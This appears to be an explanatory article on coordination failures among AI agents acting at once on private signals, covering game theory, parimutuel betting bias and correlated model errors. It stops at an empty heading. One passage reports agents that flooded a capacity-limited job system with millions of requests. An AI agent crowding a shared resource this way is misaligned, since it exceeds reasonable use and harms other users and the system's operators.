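# Coordination failures when many AI agents act simultaneously on private signals

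## What it means to act at once on private information

In many decisions, a large number of agents choose at about the same time, each knows something the others do not, and how well a choice turns out depends on what everybody else chose. Bettors just before a race are in this position, as are drivers picking a road and depositors deciding whether to leave a shaky bank. Economists and game theorists have studied such situations for decades and have repeatedly found that the collective result can be bad even when no individual made a mistake. Here, a coordination failure is a collective result that is worse, or less accurate, than the same agents could have reached if they had pooled what they knew or had known the totals of everyone's choices. Software agents that run on large language models have begun to trade and make bookings on people's behalf, so they can now face this problem too.

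At the end of September 2026, the American brokerage Robinhood gave all of its roughly 29 million customers access to trading agents that run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a feature called a Loop, in which the customer writes an instruction in plain English and the agent checks the market every morning and trades when certain conditions hold. Suppose ten thousand customers set a Loop to look for bargains at the opening. Their agents have different information, such as a supplier's accounts, a paid data feed, or a hunch that the owner typed in. Four thousand of them conclude that the same small company is cheap and send orders to buy within half a minute. Any one of these orders would have made money alone, but each agent learns of the others only from the price it pays, and together they push that price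 above what the company is worth.

Each agent acted on a private signal, which is noisy information about the true state of things that only that agent sees. The agents moved simultaneously, meaning each chose before it could see the others' choices. The aggregate outcome is the sum of all the orders; in other settings, it is the final pool of bets or the number of people who turn up at a restaurant.

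Agents can act at different times and still be acting simultaneously in effect, if none sees what the others did before deciding. An agent that reads the market at 9:30:00, reasons for forty seconds and sends its order at 9:30:40 knows no more about the others than if it had ordered at 9:30:00. Even if everyone else traded in between, it learned nothing from their trades. Robinhood lets customers require their approval before each trade, which makes the agent's information older still unless it checks the market again after the owner approves. Racetracks display provisional odds and update them at intervals, so bettors can in principle see one another's money arrive, but much of it arrives just before the race. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2009), in *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?*, therefore treat the last minute of betting as a single simultaneous game.

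### Substitutes and complements

Whether a crowd hurts or helps its members depends on the payoffs. For example, two agents might both notice an underpriced share in a thin market with room for one buyer. The numbers are what the first agent earns.

| | Other agent buys | Other agent stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Buy** | −1 | +4 |
| **Stay out** | 0 | 0 |

Buying earns an agent less when the other agent buys too, so game theorists call the two purchases strategic substitutes. The pair would do best if exactly one of them bought, but nothing determines which one. If the two are copies of the same program with the same instructions, the only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy is for each to buy with probability 0.8. At that rate, buying earns an average of 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0, the same as staying out, so neither can do better by changing its strategy. Both then buy 64 percent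 of the time, and the pair earns nothing on average from an opportunity worth 4.

Suppose the two agents now hold money in a fund that is sound if neither withdraws but has to sell assets at a loss if either does.

| | Other agent stays | Other agent withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | +1 | −4 |
| **Withdraw** | 0 | 0 |

Staying pays more when the other agent stays, so the two choices are strategic complements. It is stable for both agents to stay or for both to leave, and both prefer the first outcome. But an agent should stay only if it believes the other is more than 80 percent likely to stay. Below that it should leave, even if it is quite sure that the fund is sound.

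Adding private information to the two tables means making the payoffs depend on a state that each agent observes only with noise, such as how underpriced the share is or how healthy the fund is. Each agent then has to estimate both the state and what the others' signals will have led them to do. The second estimate can override the first. A depositor with good news about the fund may still withdraw because it suspects that others have had bad news, or that others suspect it has.

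### Two notions of equilibrium

A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every signal the agent might receive. In equilibrium, each agent's rule is the best one available given its own signal and a correct view of the rules the others follow. An agent that meets this demanding standard of rationality understands the game and the other agents' strategies, but it does not know which signals they received, so it does not know the total of their actions.

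A rational expectations equilibrium also requires that no agent wants to trade differently after seeing the final price. Agents learn from that price and can revise their positions accordingly.

Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $100 or nothing, with even odds, and a hundred agents may each buy or sell one share at a fixed price of $50, all at once. Each has a private signal that is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. An agent with a good signal values the share at $60 and buys; one with a bad signal values it at $40 and sells. These choices form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Say that 58 buy and 42 sell. Each good signal multiplies the odds that the share is worth $100 by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each bad one divides them by the same amount. The surplus of sixteen good signals therefore gives odds of 1.5 to the sixteenth power, about 657 to 1, or a probability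 of 99.8 percent. No agent, when it acted, could put that probability above 60 percent. The 42 sellers have accepted $50 for a share that is almost certainly worth $100, and they would reverse their orders if they could see the count. In a rational expectations equilibrium they could, and the price could not stay at $50.

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of a betting pool, the Bayes-Nash equilibrium does not approach the rational expectations equilibrium, however many bettors join. The bettors fully expect the money to lean towards the likelier winner and allow for that when they bet, but the gap remains because they cannot make their bets depend on the final odds. Ottaviani and Sørensen contrast this with a double auction that Philip Reny and Motty Perry analysed in 2006, where traders name a reservation price, the most they would pay or the least they would accept. Such an order ("buy,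 but not above $70") takes effect only if the price is acceptable, and as the number of traders grows, the result converges to rational expectations. The gap therefore comes largely from the market's rules, which limit what an agent can express, and cleverer agents under the same rules would still face it.

Rational expectations equilibrium, though, is only a benchmark. It describes a state in which everyone has already learned from a price that their own orders produced, but it does not specify how they got there.

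### Three kinds of failure

The first kind is a price that reflects too little of the group's information, like the price of the $50 share above. It can occur even when no agent makes a mistake or has a direct reason to care what the others do. In that example, the other agents' orders had no effect on what a trade earned. The same failure appears in betting pools, where favorites win more often than their share of the stakes implies.

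Crowding, where too many agents take the same option for it to be worthwhile, is a problem of strategic substitutes. It arises more because several agents act on information at once than because information is wasted. Agents can crowd even when their signals are independent or when they know the state with certainty, as the first table showed.

The third kind is the self-fulfilling run, which requires strategic complements, meaning each agent has more reason to act when others do. Depositors withdraw because they expect others to withdraw, and their withdrawals fulfil that expectation, even though the fund's assets may have been sound.

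All three can arise among rational agents whose signals are independent. Shared errors make some of them worse, since agents that misread the news in the same way crowd more tightly. Shared errors are necessary only for a different failure, in which a large group is wrong even after pooling everything it knows. With a hundred independent signals that are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is wrong in about 2 percent of cases. If all hundred agents receive the same signal, the figure is 40 percent. Publishing the total is therefore a better remedy for agents that hold good information but cannot see one another than for agents that share the same error.

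Pooling private information is hard even when agents can talk before they act. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test in which groups of four agents discussed and then voted on two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favored the worse option, and the decisive facts were scattered among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups running the other models did so between 17 and 36 percent of the time.

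### Why AI agents make the question pressing

Differences between people help protect human crowds from coordination failures, but agents that run on the same model differ much less. When Anthropic started thirty agents on one model at the same time and told them to build a game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that queried the system thirty times a second, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117.

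The queue is an almost pure case of crowding. It is harder to say how much of the crowding came from the agents' similarity, since any self-interested agents would have had a reason to ask faster than their rivals. Anthropic also expects deployed agents to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and will not all run on its Claude models. That seems right for Robinhood's customers, who write their own instructions. But the demonstration Roberts saw offered only three models, and every customer gets the same outside data services free for a limited period. Roberts worries about agents conferring with one another and moving in or out of an asset together, though similar models reading similar data at the opening bell can move together without communicating.

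Little money is involved so far. According to The Information, Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for their agents by early July 2026. They mostly used them to experiment, and some used them for research rather than trading. By late September the number of accounts had passed 150,000. A Chinese transcript of the company's October earnings call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), puts the assets in these accounts at over $250 million, or about 0.06 percent of the nearly $400 billion on the whole platform. Robinhood also says that agents transact on its platform nearly 30 million times a day. That would be about 200 transactions a day per account, so the figure very likely includes requests for data as well as trades.

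Sums of this size will not move the stock market, but they could move a thinly traded share, and crowding depends on the total in one place. Human approval of each trade is also optional. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* warns that an agent may trade without the customer's direct input on each transaction. Other firms, including eToro and Coinbase, let customers connect their own agents. There is less evidence on booking. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* notes that customers can link an agent to a virtual card to book flights and restaurants, but it doesn't establish how often agents do so.

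### Where the problem sits among multi-agent risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, provides the most widely used classification of multi-agent failures. It sorts them by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal, conflict is failure among agents with different goals, and collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wanted. The report also lists seven risk factors that can cause these failures, including information asymmetries and destabilising dynamics.

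The report defines miscoordination more narrowly than everyday usage does. Two agents that want the same prize qualify only if they are content for either of them to have it. One experiment in the report that fits this definition put a model trained on American driving rules, under which cars pull right for an ambulance, on the same road as a model trained on Indian rules, under which they pull left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Crowding among rival traders falls under conflict instead, as does the report's example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town and later cancels all but one. Bank runs are harder to classify because depositors would all prefer that everyone left their money in, which is close to a common goal. The report mentions runs under conflict, as something assistants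 might set off by moving users' money between products too readily.

The distinction between miscoordination and conflict matters because Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, except where agents must decide in a split second or communication takes too many resources. They are less hopeful about conflict, since more capable agents may pursue their separate interests more effectively. Most of what follows concerns agents that have separate interests or no time to communicate.

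A single simultaneous move has no dynamics, but when the game repeats, destabilising ones can arise if each round's total becomes part of the next round's signals, because agents can then react to the effects of their own actions. The report's main example is the flash crash of 2010, when automated traders helped to drive American share prices down and back up within minutes. A footnote adds that synchronisation can be enough to cause instability if agents with similar strategies all sell at once on highly correlated signals, and that the problem could be much worse if a handful of models were behind a vast number of seemingly different agents. The report also cites theoretical work on auctions whose rules make honest bidding the best policy, where automated bidders' adjustments to one another can prevent bids from ever settling at what the goods are worth to them.

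Mispricing does not clearly fit any of the three failure modes. A betting pool only moves money from losers to winners, so wrong odds cannot make the bettors poorer as a group, and by the report's definitions they have not failed to cooperate. Wrong odds instead harm anyone who relies on them as a forecast.

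## How betting pools misprice when nobody sees the final totals

In a parimutuel pool, all stakes go into one pot, and the people who backed the winner share it in proportion to what they staked. Racetracks in the United States and Japan run their betting this way. The operator first keeps a percentage, called the takeout, for taxes and expenses. Suppose bettors stake $1,000 on a race, $600 of it on one horse, and the takeout is 20 percent. If that horse wins, its backers divide $800, so each dollar staked returns 800/600, or about $1.33. The final stakes determine this payout, including bets placed after a bettor has paid, so no one knows it until betting closes.

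The market probability of an outcome is the share of the pool staked on it, here 60 percent. The average return on a dollar is

(1 − takeout) × true probability ÷ market probability.

Horse-racing pools show a favorite-longshot bias, in which favorites win more often, and longshots less often, than their market probabilities imply. If those probabilities matched the horses' true chances, every bet would lose the same percentage on average, equal to the takeout. In *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) used records of all 6.4 million horse starts in American races between 1992 and 2001. Backing the favorite in every race lost 5.5 percent of the money staked, betting at random lost 23 percent, and backing horses at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61 percent.

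### A pool of ten bettors

Ottaviani and Sørensen's model produces this bias among bettors who are rational and indifferent to risk. In its simplest form, there are two possible outcomes. All bettors start with the same prior probability that outcome 1 will happen, and each updates it using a private signal to reach a private belief, p. The signals are independent given the true outcome. All bettors must then simultaneously stake one unit on one of the outcomes. There is no takeout.

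Let c₁ be the chance that any other bettor backs outcome 1 when outcome 1 is true, and c₂ the chance that any other bettor backs outcome 2 when outcome 2 is true. In a large pool, c₁ is also the share of the money on outcome 1 if it wins, so a winning unit on it pays 1/c₁. A bettor with belief p therefore expects p/c₁ from backing outcome 1 and (1 − p)/c₂ from backing outcome 2. The two are equal when

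p/(1 − p) = c₁/c₂.

Bettors with beliefs above this cutoff back outcome 1, and the rest back outcome 2. The cutoff in turn determines c₁ and c₂. Only one cutoff satisfies the equation, and it gives the Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

Suppose the prior is one half, and each bettor's belief p that outcome 1 is true has density 2p when outcome 1 is true and 2(1 − p) when outcome 2 is true. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2008) use the same signals to illustrate their theory in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias*. High beliefs are more common when outcome 1 is true, and the ratio of the two densities is p/(1 − p), as Bayes' rule requires. The outcomes are symmetric, so a bettor backs outcome 1 when p exceeds one half. When outcome 1 is true, this happens with probability 1 − (½)² = 0.75, and bettors are equally likely to be right when outcome 2 is true.

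Suppose ten such bettors stake a dollar each. A bet on outcome 1 is three times as likely when outcome 1 is true as when it is false, so anyone who sees the bets afterwards can update on them as with the $50 share earlier, using a factor of 3 instead of 1.5. If six bets fall on outcome 1 and four on outcome 2, the surplus of two gives odds of 3², or 9 to 1, which is a probability of 0.90, while the market probability is only 0.60.

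| Bets on outcome 1, out of 10 | Market probability | Probability by Bayes' rule | Return on a winning dollar | Average profit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.012 | $3.33 | −$0.96 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | $2.50 | −$0.75 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | $2.00 | $0.00 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.90 | $1.67 | +$0.50 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.988 | $1.43 | +$0.41 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.999 | $1.25 | +$0.25 |

At every uneven split in the table, the favorite is too cheap and the longshot too expensive. (If all ten bettors agree, the market probability is 1, which is too high, but only by about one part in 59,000.)

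Adding bettors strengthens the evidence but doesn't improve the price. In a very large pool, about 75 percent of the money goes to the true outcome. If the signals are independent, a 75 to 25 split among 100 bettors implies odds of 3⁵⁰ to 1, which is practically certainty, yet the market probability is still 0.75.

### Why rational bettors leave the gap open

The bettors in the model know that whichever outcome attracts more money will turn out to be underpriced, but when they bet they do not know which outcome that will be. A bettor in a large pool who gives outcome 1 a probability of 0.6 correctly expects a winning dollar to return $1.33, whichever side wins. A dollar on outcome 1 is therefore worth 0.6 × $1.33, or $0.80, and a dollar on outcome 2 is worth $0.53. Outcome 1 is the best choice available, even though it will lose 40 percent of the time.

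Crowding on the likely winner can make the less likely outcome the better bet. Suppose we change the example so that everyone knows beforehand that outcome 1 has a 70 percent chance, and keep the signals as informative as before. The cutoff equation then gives about 0.58, so a bettor who thinks outcome 1 is 55 percent likely should back outcome 2. If outcome 1 wins, 86 percent of the money will be on it and a dollar will return $1.16. If outcome 2 wins, 61 percent will be on it and a dollar will return $1.64. For this bettor, a dollar on outcome 2 returns $0.74 on average, and a dollar on outcome 1 returns $0.64.

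Once the totals are public, a quarter of the bettors in the original large pool can see they are on the losing side and would like to switch. In a real pool it is too late, but in a rational expectations equilibrium they could. Everyone would then bet on the true outcome, so its market probability would be 1, a winning dollar would return exactly a dollar, and nobody would gain by switching again.

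The bias remains even when bettors can express doubt by splitting their stakes, which the fixed one-dollar bet prevents. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2010) analyzed two bettors who can each divide a stake between two equally likely outcomes. Under the paper's formula, if each has a signal that is right 75 percent of the time, each puts about 78 percent of the stake on the outcome that the signal favors. When the two signals agree, the market probability is 0.78, while Bayes' rule gives 0.90.

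Betting pools can also misprice when bettors see the totals but don't learn from them. *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) contrasts its model with a 1996 model by Jan Potters and Jörgen Wit. In the 1996 model, bettors can adjust their bets at the final odds but ignore what those odds imply about other people's signals, and the favorite-longshot bias still appears.

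### When noise outweighs information

A pool can also become lopsided by luck. If the prior is even and a bet on an outcome is r times as likely when that outcome is true as when it is false, then b₁ bets on outcome 1 and b₂ on outcome 2 imply true odds of r^(b₁ − b₂), while the market odds are b₁/b₂. In the worked example r is 3, so a split of six to four implies true odds of 9 to 1 against market odds of 1.5 to 1.

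As signals weaken, the gap closes and then reverses. If bettors are right only 55 percent of the time, r is 1.22 and the same split implies odds of 1.49 to 1, so the market probability of 0.60 is almost exactly correct. If they are right 52 percent of the time, the true probability is 0.54 and the favorite is overpriced, which is known as the reverse favorite-longshot bias.

The number of bettors matters because it increases the surplus behind any given percentage. One hundred bettors who are each right 55 percent of the time and split 60 to 40 imply a probability of 0.98 for the favorite. The 2006 paper shows the change of sign in very small pools, with signals that are right two-thirds of the time:

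- If both of two bettors back a horse, its market probability is 1 and its true probability is 0.80.
- If two of three do so, both figures are 0.67.
- If three of four do so, the market probability is 0.75 and the true probability is again 0.80.

Lotteries are the extreme case of noise, because players know nothing about which numbers will come up. Every combination has the same chance, and winners share the jackpot, so a popular combination pays each holder less. The combinations with the highest market probability are therefore always the worst bets. Lottery designers usually set the number of combinations close to the number of players, so the number of people who pick each one varies a good deal by chance. If there were far more players than combinations, the bets would spread out almost evenly and the mispricing would matter little.

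More possible outcomes move a racing pool in the same direction. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's version of the worked example with ten equally likely horses, each bettor picks the winner 29 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for any particular loser. In a large pool, a horse must attract about 16 percent of the bets, rather than the average 10 percent, before its share counts as evidence in its favor. With many outcomes and few bettors, noise dominates and the bias shrinks or reverses. This fits earlier findings of a smaller bias in "exotic" bets, such as naming the first two horses in order, which have many more possible outcomes than bets on the winner.

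Takeout and abstention affect the bias by changing who bets. In the worked example, a bettor with a belief of exactly one half loses a third of the stake on average, so they will bet only if the enjoyment of betting is worth at least 33 cents on the dollar. If it is worth less, people with middling beliefs drop out and those with strong ones remain. In a large pool where it is worth 11 cents, only people with beliefs above 0.8 or below 0.2 bet, about 40 percent of people. Each remaining bet is then nine times as likely to be on the true outcome as on the false one, and a surplus of two bets implies odds of 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Raising the takeout, like reducing the enjoyment, leaves fewer bets, makes each one more informative, and strengthens the bias at a given split. When the takeout is at least as large as the value of the enjoyment, nobody bets.

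### Rival explanations

Older explanations of the bias do not involve private information. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed in 1965 that bettors enjoy risk. Longshots are riskier than favorites, so risk-loving bettors keep betting on longshots even when the average return is lower.

Richard Griffith, who first documented the bias in 1949, suggested that people overestimate small probabilities. Snowberg and Wolfers found that a standard psychological formula for this error closely fits bets on winners. Their estimate implies that bettors treat a 1 percent chance as if it were about 1.6 percent.

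Mukhtar Ali's 1977 explanation assumes that bettors have different priors and no private information. Each stakes the same amount on whichever horse looks underpriced. Suppose there are two horses and beliefs about the favorite's chances are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9. The median belief is 0.7, but the market probability settles at 0.64, because at that point 64 percent of bettors hold a higher belief and back the favorite. This is a favorite-longshot bias only if the median bettor is right, which Ali has to assume.

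The takeout can also produce the bias when informed bettors all have the same information. William Hurley and Lawrence McDonough showed in 1995 that such bettors stop backing a favorite before its market probability reaches its true chance of winning. With a 20 percent takeout and a true chance of 0.75, they stop when the market probability reaches 0.60, because further bets on the favorite would lose money on average.

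### What racetrack data can separate

Returns on win bets can't show whether bettors love risk or misjudge probabilities, because, as Snowberg and Wolfers point out, either theory can be fitted to any pattern of returns. They therefore used each theory to predict the prices of exotic bets, such as bets on which horses finish first and second in order. Win bets at odds from 4 to 1 to 9 to 1 all lose about 18 percent. If bettors misjudge probabilities one horse at a time, a bet on the 4-to-1 horse to win with the 9-to-1 horse second should return about as much as a bet on the reverse order. If bettors love risk, the reverse order should return less, because it is the longer shot. The misjudgement theory gave the more accurate prediction for 58 percent of 197,551 bets on the first two horses in order, and for 71 percent of 137,756 bets on the first three.

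That is good evidence against love of risk, but what it means for private information is less clear. Snowberg and Wolfers at one point group Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory with misjudged probabilities, but later they list information asymmetry among the explanations that would make the same predictions as love of risk if bettors judge a combined bet as a single gamble.

Bets placed just before the race provide a more direct test. If bettors are acting on private information, these bets should predict the result. If the bias comes only from tastes or misjudgements, two horses with the same final odds should earn the same return, regardless of how their odds moved. Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues (2025), in *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?*, tested these predictions on 894,127 starts in Japanese races from 2004 to 2023. Nearly half the money in a typical race arrived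 in the last five minutes. Among horses with similar final odds, those whose odds had fallen by 10 percent in those five minutes returned about 3.4 yen more per 100 yen staked. At typical odds, this was 14 times the difference in return between two horses whose final odds were 10 percent apart. Simple comparisons showed no such pattern for odds movements earlier in the last half hour.

Two other results fit the information model. The bias was much weaker on bad tracks, where private information about a horse is presumably less reliable, and the estimate reversed on the worst tracks. It was also weaker in bets on the first two finishers in either order, which have more possible outcomes. The model less easily explains why the bias was weaker in races where more of the money came late, since late money is supposed to carry the information. Hanyu and colleagues suggest that a late rush includes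 many people with weak signals, as the model's account of abstention would imply, but their data do not show who chose not to bet.

They also simulated races using only the information model and analysed the results with a standard statistical method for inferring bettors' preferences. A model in which bettors distort probabilities fit best, even though the simulated bettors did not distort them. Some of the earlier evidence for distorted probabilities may therefore have come from private information that researchers left out. However, the simulation used only final odds on winners, so it does not address Snowberg and Wolfers's evidence from exotic bets. And when Hanyu and colleagues allowed for late movements in the odds, the ordinary relation between odds and returns weakened by less than a third.

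Hidden totals cannot fully explain the bias, because it also exists where bettors see the price. The economist Whelan notes that it appears in competitive fixed-odds markets, which theories of parimutuel pools cannot explain, and shows that disagreement among gamblers combined with risk-averse bookmakers could produce it. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million trades on Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19 percent of the money spent, although this estimate is imprecise, and purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.8 percent. But when the researchers grouped related contracts by event and counted every event equally, the cheap contracts gained 4 percent. The two-sided bias was robust in politics and cryptocurrency and absent in sports. The researchers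 could not trace it to a single cause.

Private information most likely causes part of the racetrack bias. It explains why late money predicts winners and why the bias depends on the weather, whereas a general fondness for longshots explains neither. Misjudged probabilities probably contribute as well, and neither kind of evidence reliably shows how much of the bias comes from each cause.

### Recovering the information from the odds

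An observer who knows how the bettors chose can correct the odds after betting closes. In the worked example, this means replacing 0.60 with 0.90 and 0.70 with 0.988. The bets contain the information, and the mistake is reading a share of the money as a probability.

The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the observer knows the bettors. Six bets out of ten imply a probability of 0.90 if each bettor is right 75 percent of the time, but 0.60 if each is right 55 percent of the time. The prior also matters. In the variation where everyone knew that outcome 1 had a 70 percent chance, bettors back it readily, so six bets out of ten is a low total. The correct probability is then about 0.44, lower than with an even prior. An observer who does not know the signals or the prior can instead check across many past pools how often outcomes with a given market probability actually happened.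 That works as long as the mix of bettors and events stays the same.

The corrected probability is a useful forecast, but it does not help the bettors, who have already paid. If bettors could see a corrected forecast before betting closed, they would bet differently, and the old correction would no longer apply.

### When the bettors are AI agents

The nearest existing case is computer-assisted wagering, in which programs compare the current pool with their own estimates of each horse's chances and bet where the two differ. According to the racing newspaper DRF (2025), these programs account for about 25 to 35 percent of American parimutuel betting and can place thousands of bets in the last update before a race. They see the provisional odds but not one another's final orders, so at that moment they are moving simultaneously. The New York Racing Association now requires such betting to stop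 one minute before the race in all pools it had not already restricted (McKenna, 2026, *NYRA to implement new guardrails for CAW activity*). TrueNicks' *NYRA Seeing Reduced Volatility in Late Odds Changes* reports that late swings in the odds have since become smaller. However, the model is about accuracy, and steadier odds are not necessarily more accurate.

The model applies to AI bettors only if they commit their money before seeing the final pool and cannot make bets conditional on the final odds. Their signals must also be informative and independent given the true outcome, which is doubtful for copies of one AI model reading the same data. Finally, there must be enough bettors, with stakes of similar size, for the surplus of bets to outweigh chance. Ten agents with poor information could produce a reverse bias instead.

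When the outcomes start out equally likely, the equilibrium strategy is to back whichever one seems more likely, and even an agent that ignores the other agents will do that. With an uneven prior, an agent has to work out how heavily the others will bet on the favorite, which is why someone in the example who gave outcome 1 a 55 percent chance did better to back outcome 2. An observer who assumed that agents made this calculation would misread the bets of agents that did not.

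AI agents would also need a reason to bet. People at a racetrack may accept an average loss because they enjoy betting, but an agent instructed only to make money has no such reason. Under the model, no one would bet in a pool open only to such agents, since none could expect to profit from others who are equally rational and unwilling to lose. The pool would work if the agents' owners required them to take part, as in a forecasting contest, or if less informed people supplied money for them to win.

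Uninformed bets make the odds less accurate. Suppose 100 agents with the signals from the worked example each stake a dollar, and uninformed people stake $50 on each of two equally likely outcomes. If 75 of the agents back the true outcome, it receives $125 of the $200 pool, which gives it a market probability of 0.625. The agents make an average profit of 20 cents per dollar staked, at the other bettors' expense. Letting the agents revise their bets after seeing the total would help, but even if they all moved to the true outcome, its market probability would rise only to 0.75. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that completely removing the bias in such a pool would require informed bettors with unlimited money.

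## Why adding agents does not help when their errors are shared

The betting-pool model assumes independent signals, but copies of one AI model that read the same news are unlikely to have them. The more strongly the copies' errors are correlated, the more accuracy is lost, and even a moderate correlation removes most of the benefit of using many agents.

### The floor under the average error

Suppose N agents each estimate the value of the same share. Over many such estimates, each agent's error averages zero and has variance σ². The errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, so their covariance is ρσ². The variance of the agents' average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, so

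variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] ÷ N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The term (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero as agents join, but ρσ² does not depend on N, so adding agents cannot reduce the variance of the average below ρσ². Suppose each agent's error has a standard deviation of $10. If the errors are independent, averaging ten estimates cuts the standard deviation to $3.16, and averaging a million cuts it to one cent. If ρ is 0.4, averaging ten estimates cuts it to $6.78, and averaging a million cuts it to $6.32.

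The effective number of agents is the number of independent agents whose average would be equally accurate. An average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. Setting this equal to the variance above gives

effective number = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ],

which approaches 1/ρ as N grows. The usual reference for the formula is Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*.

| Correlation ρ | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Ceiling, 1/ρ |
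|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The derivation assumes that errors average zero. If all the agents also overvalue every share by $3, that $3 stays in the average whatever N is.

For votes, the effective number is only a guide. In a simple model that Zhang (2026) applies to stock picks in *Unanimously Bullish*, a majority of three agents who are each right 70 percent of the time is right 78 percent of the time if their errors are independent, 72 percent if ρ is 0.4 and 70 percent if ρ is 0.7. These figures depend on an extra assumption, because correlations between pairs do not determine how often a majority fails. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time, and the number of wrong agents is always odd, with the four possible patterns equally likely. Then no two agents'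 errors are correlated, and the majority is right 75 percent of the time. If the number is instead always even, again with four equally likely patterns, the pairs are still uncorrelated but the majority is right only 25 percent of the time.

Pairwise correlations seem to understate how often a large group of models fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3 percent. The 5.2 percent figure is a rough estimate because it rests on 17 problems.

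### Shared errors in a betting pool

Ottaviani and Sørensen extend their betting model to cover errors that all bettors share. In this version, signals carry information only about the "information state", which is whatever bettors could learn by pooling every signal. The information state matches the true outcome with probability s. At a racetrack, s might be below 1 because nobody can foresee how the weather will affect the ground.

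In the worked example with two equally likely outcomes, each bettor now backs the outcome that matches the information state 75 percent of the time. Let P be the probability that Bayes' rule gave outcome 1 when errors were independent. It is now only the probability that the information state favors outcome 1, and the probability that outcome 1 is true is

sP + (1 − s)(1 − P).

This can never exceed s, however many people bet. The table uses an s of 0.8.

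| Bets on outcome 1, out of 10 | Market probability | True probability, independent errors | True probability, shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.80 | >0.99 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | >0.99 | 0.80 |

The shared error shrinks the favorite-longshot bias and reverses it when nine bettors agree. In a very large pool, 75 percent of the money goes to an outcome that wins 80 percent of the time, so the price is only five points too low, compared with 25 points when errors are independent. The gap is smaller because the bettors know less as a group, which leaves less information missing from the price, and not because they set prices better. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that this kind of noise helps explain why average returns at racetracks barely change over a middle range of odds.

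Each of these bettors is right 65 percent of the time, and their errors have a correlation of about 0.18, so the effective number of bettors cannot exceed 5.7. Even with unlimited bettors, the side with more money wins only 80 percent of the time. A majority vote of seven independent bettors with the same individual accuracy would do as well.

The same arithmetic applies when all copies of one AI model share a misreading, although, unlike with the weather, someone outside the pool may know better. A shared error also undermines the correction of the odds described earlier, because an observer who assumed independent errors would be nearly certain after seeing a 75 to 25 split among 100 agents, when the correct probability is 0.80.

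### How much copies of one model have in common

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured these correlations in small open-weight models. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and each had one correct and one incorrect answer. Ten agents running Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started with $100 each and traded for three rounds on each of 50 questions. An automated market maker quoted a price for each answer and raised it as agents bought. Each agent stated its answer and its confidence, and bought only if its confidence exceeded the price. Agents kept their winnings, so those with better records gained more influence on later prices.

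The market favored the correct answer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for one agent answering alone. This is good evidence that the market did not help, but the margins of error, 5.2 and 1.7 points, are too wide to show that it made the agents worse. In a separate test, markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents scored between 66.0 and 69.6 percent, and the effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48. If errors were independent, a majority of nine agents who are each right 70 percent of the time would be right 90 percent of the time.

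To compare models, Begin and colleagues ran agents from four model families separately, outside the market. Two copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.679, ranging from 0.588 for Llama to 0.833 for Mistral. Two different models had an average correlation of 0.396. With these averages, the formula makes ten copies of one model equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents, five copies each of two models equivalent to about 1.8, and ten different models equivalent to about 2.2. The study reports no accuracy for a market that mixes models, so it does not show whether the lower correlation would have produced better prices.

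These agents traded one after another rather than simultaneously and saw the current price each time, so they had more information about one another than bettors in a closed pool do. They seem to have made little use of it, since they nearly always reported confidence between 0.9 and 1.0, whatever their accuracy. The benchmark, TruthfulQA, may also exaggerate the correlation, because it targets mistakes that models pick up from the same human writing.

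### What preference optimization changes

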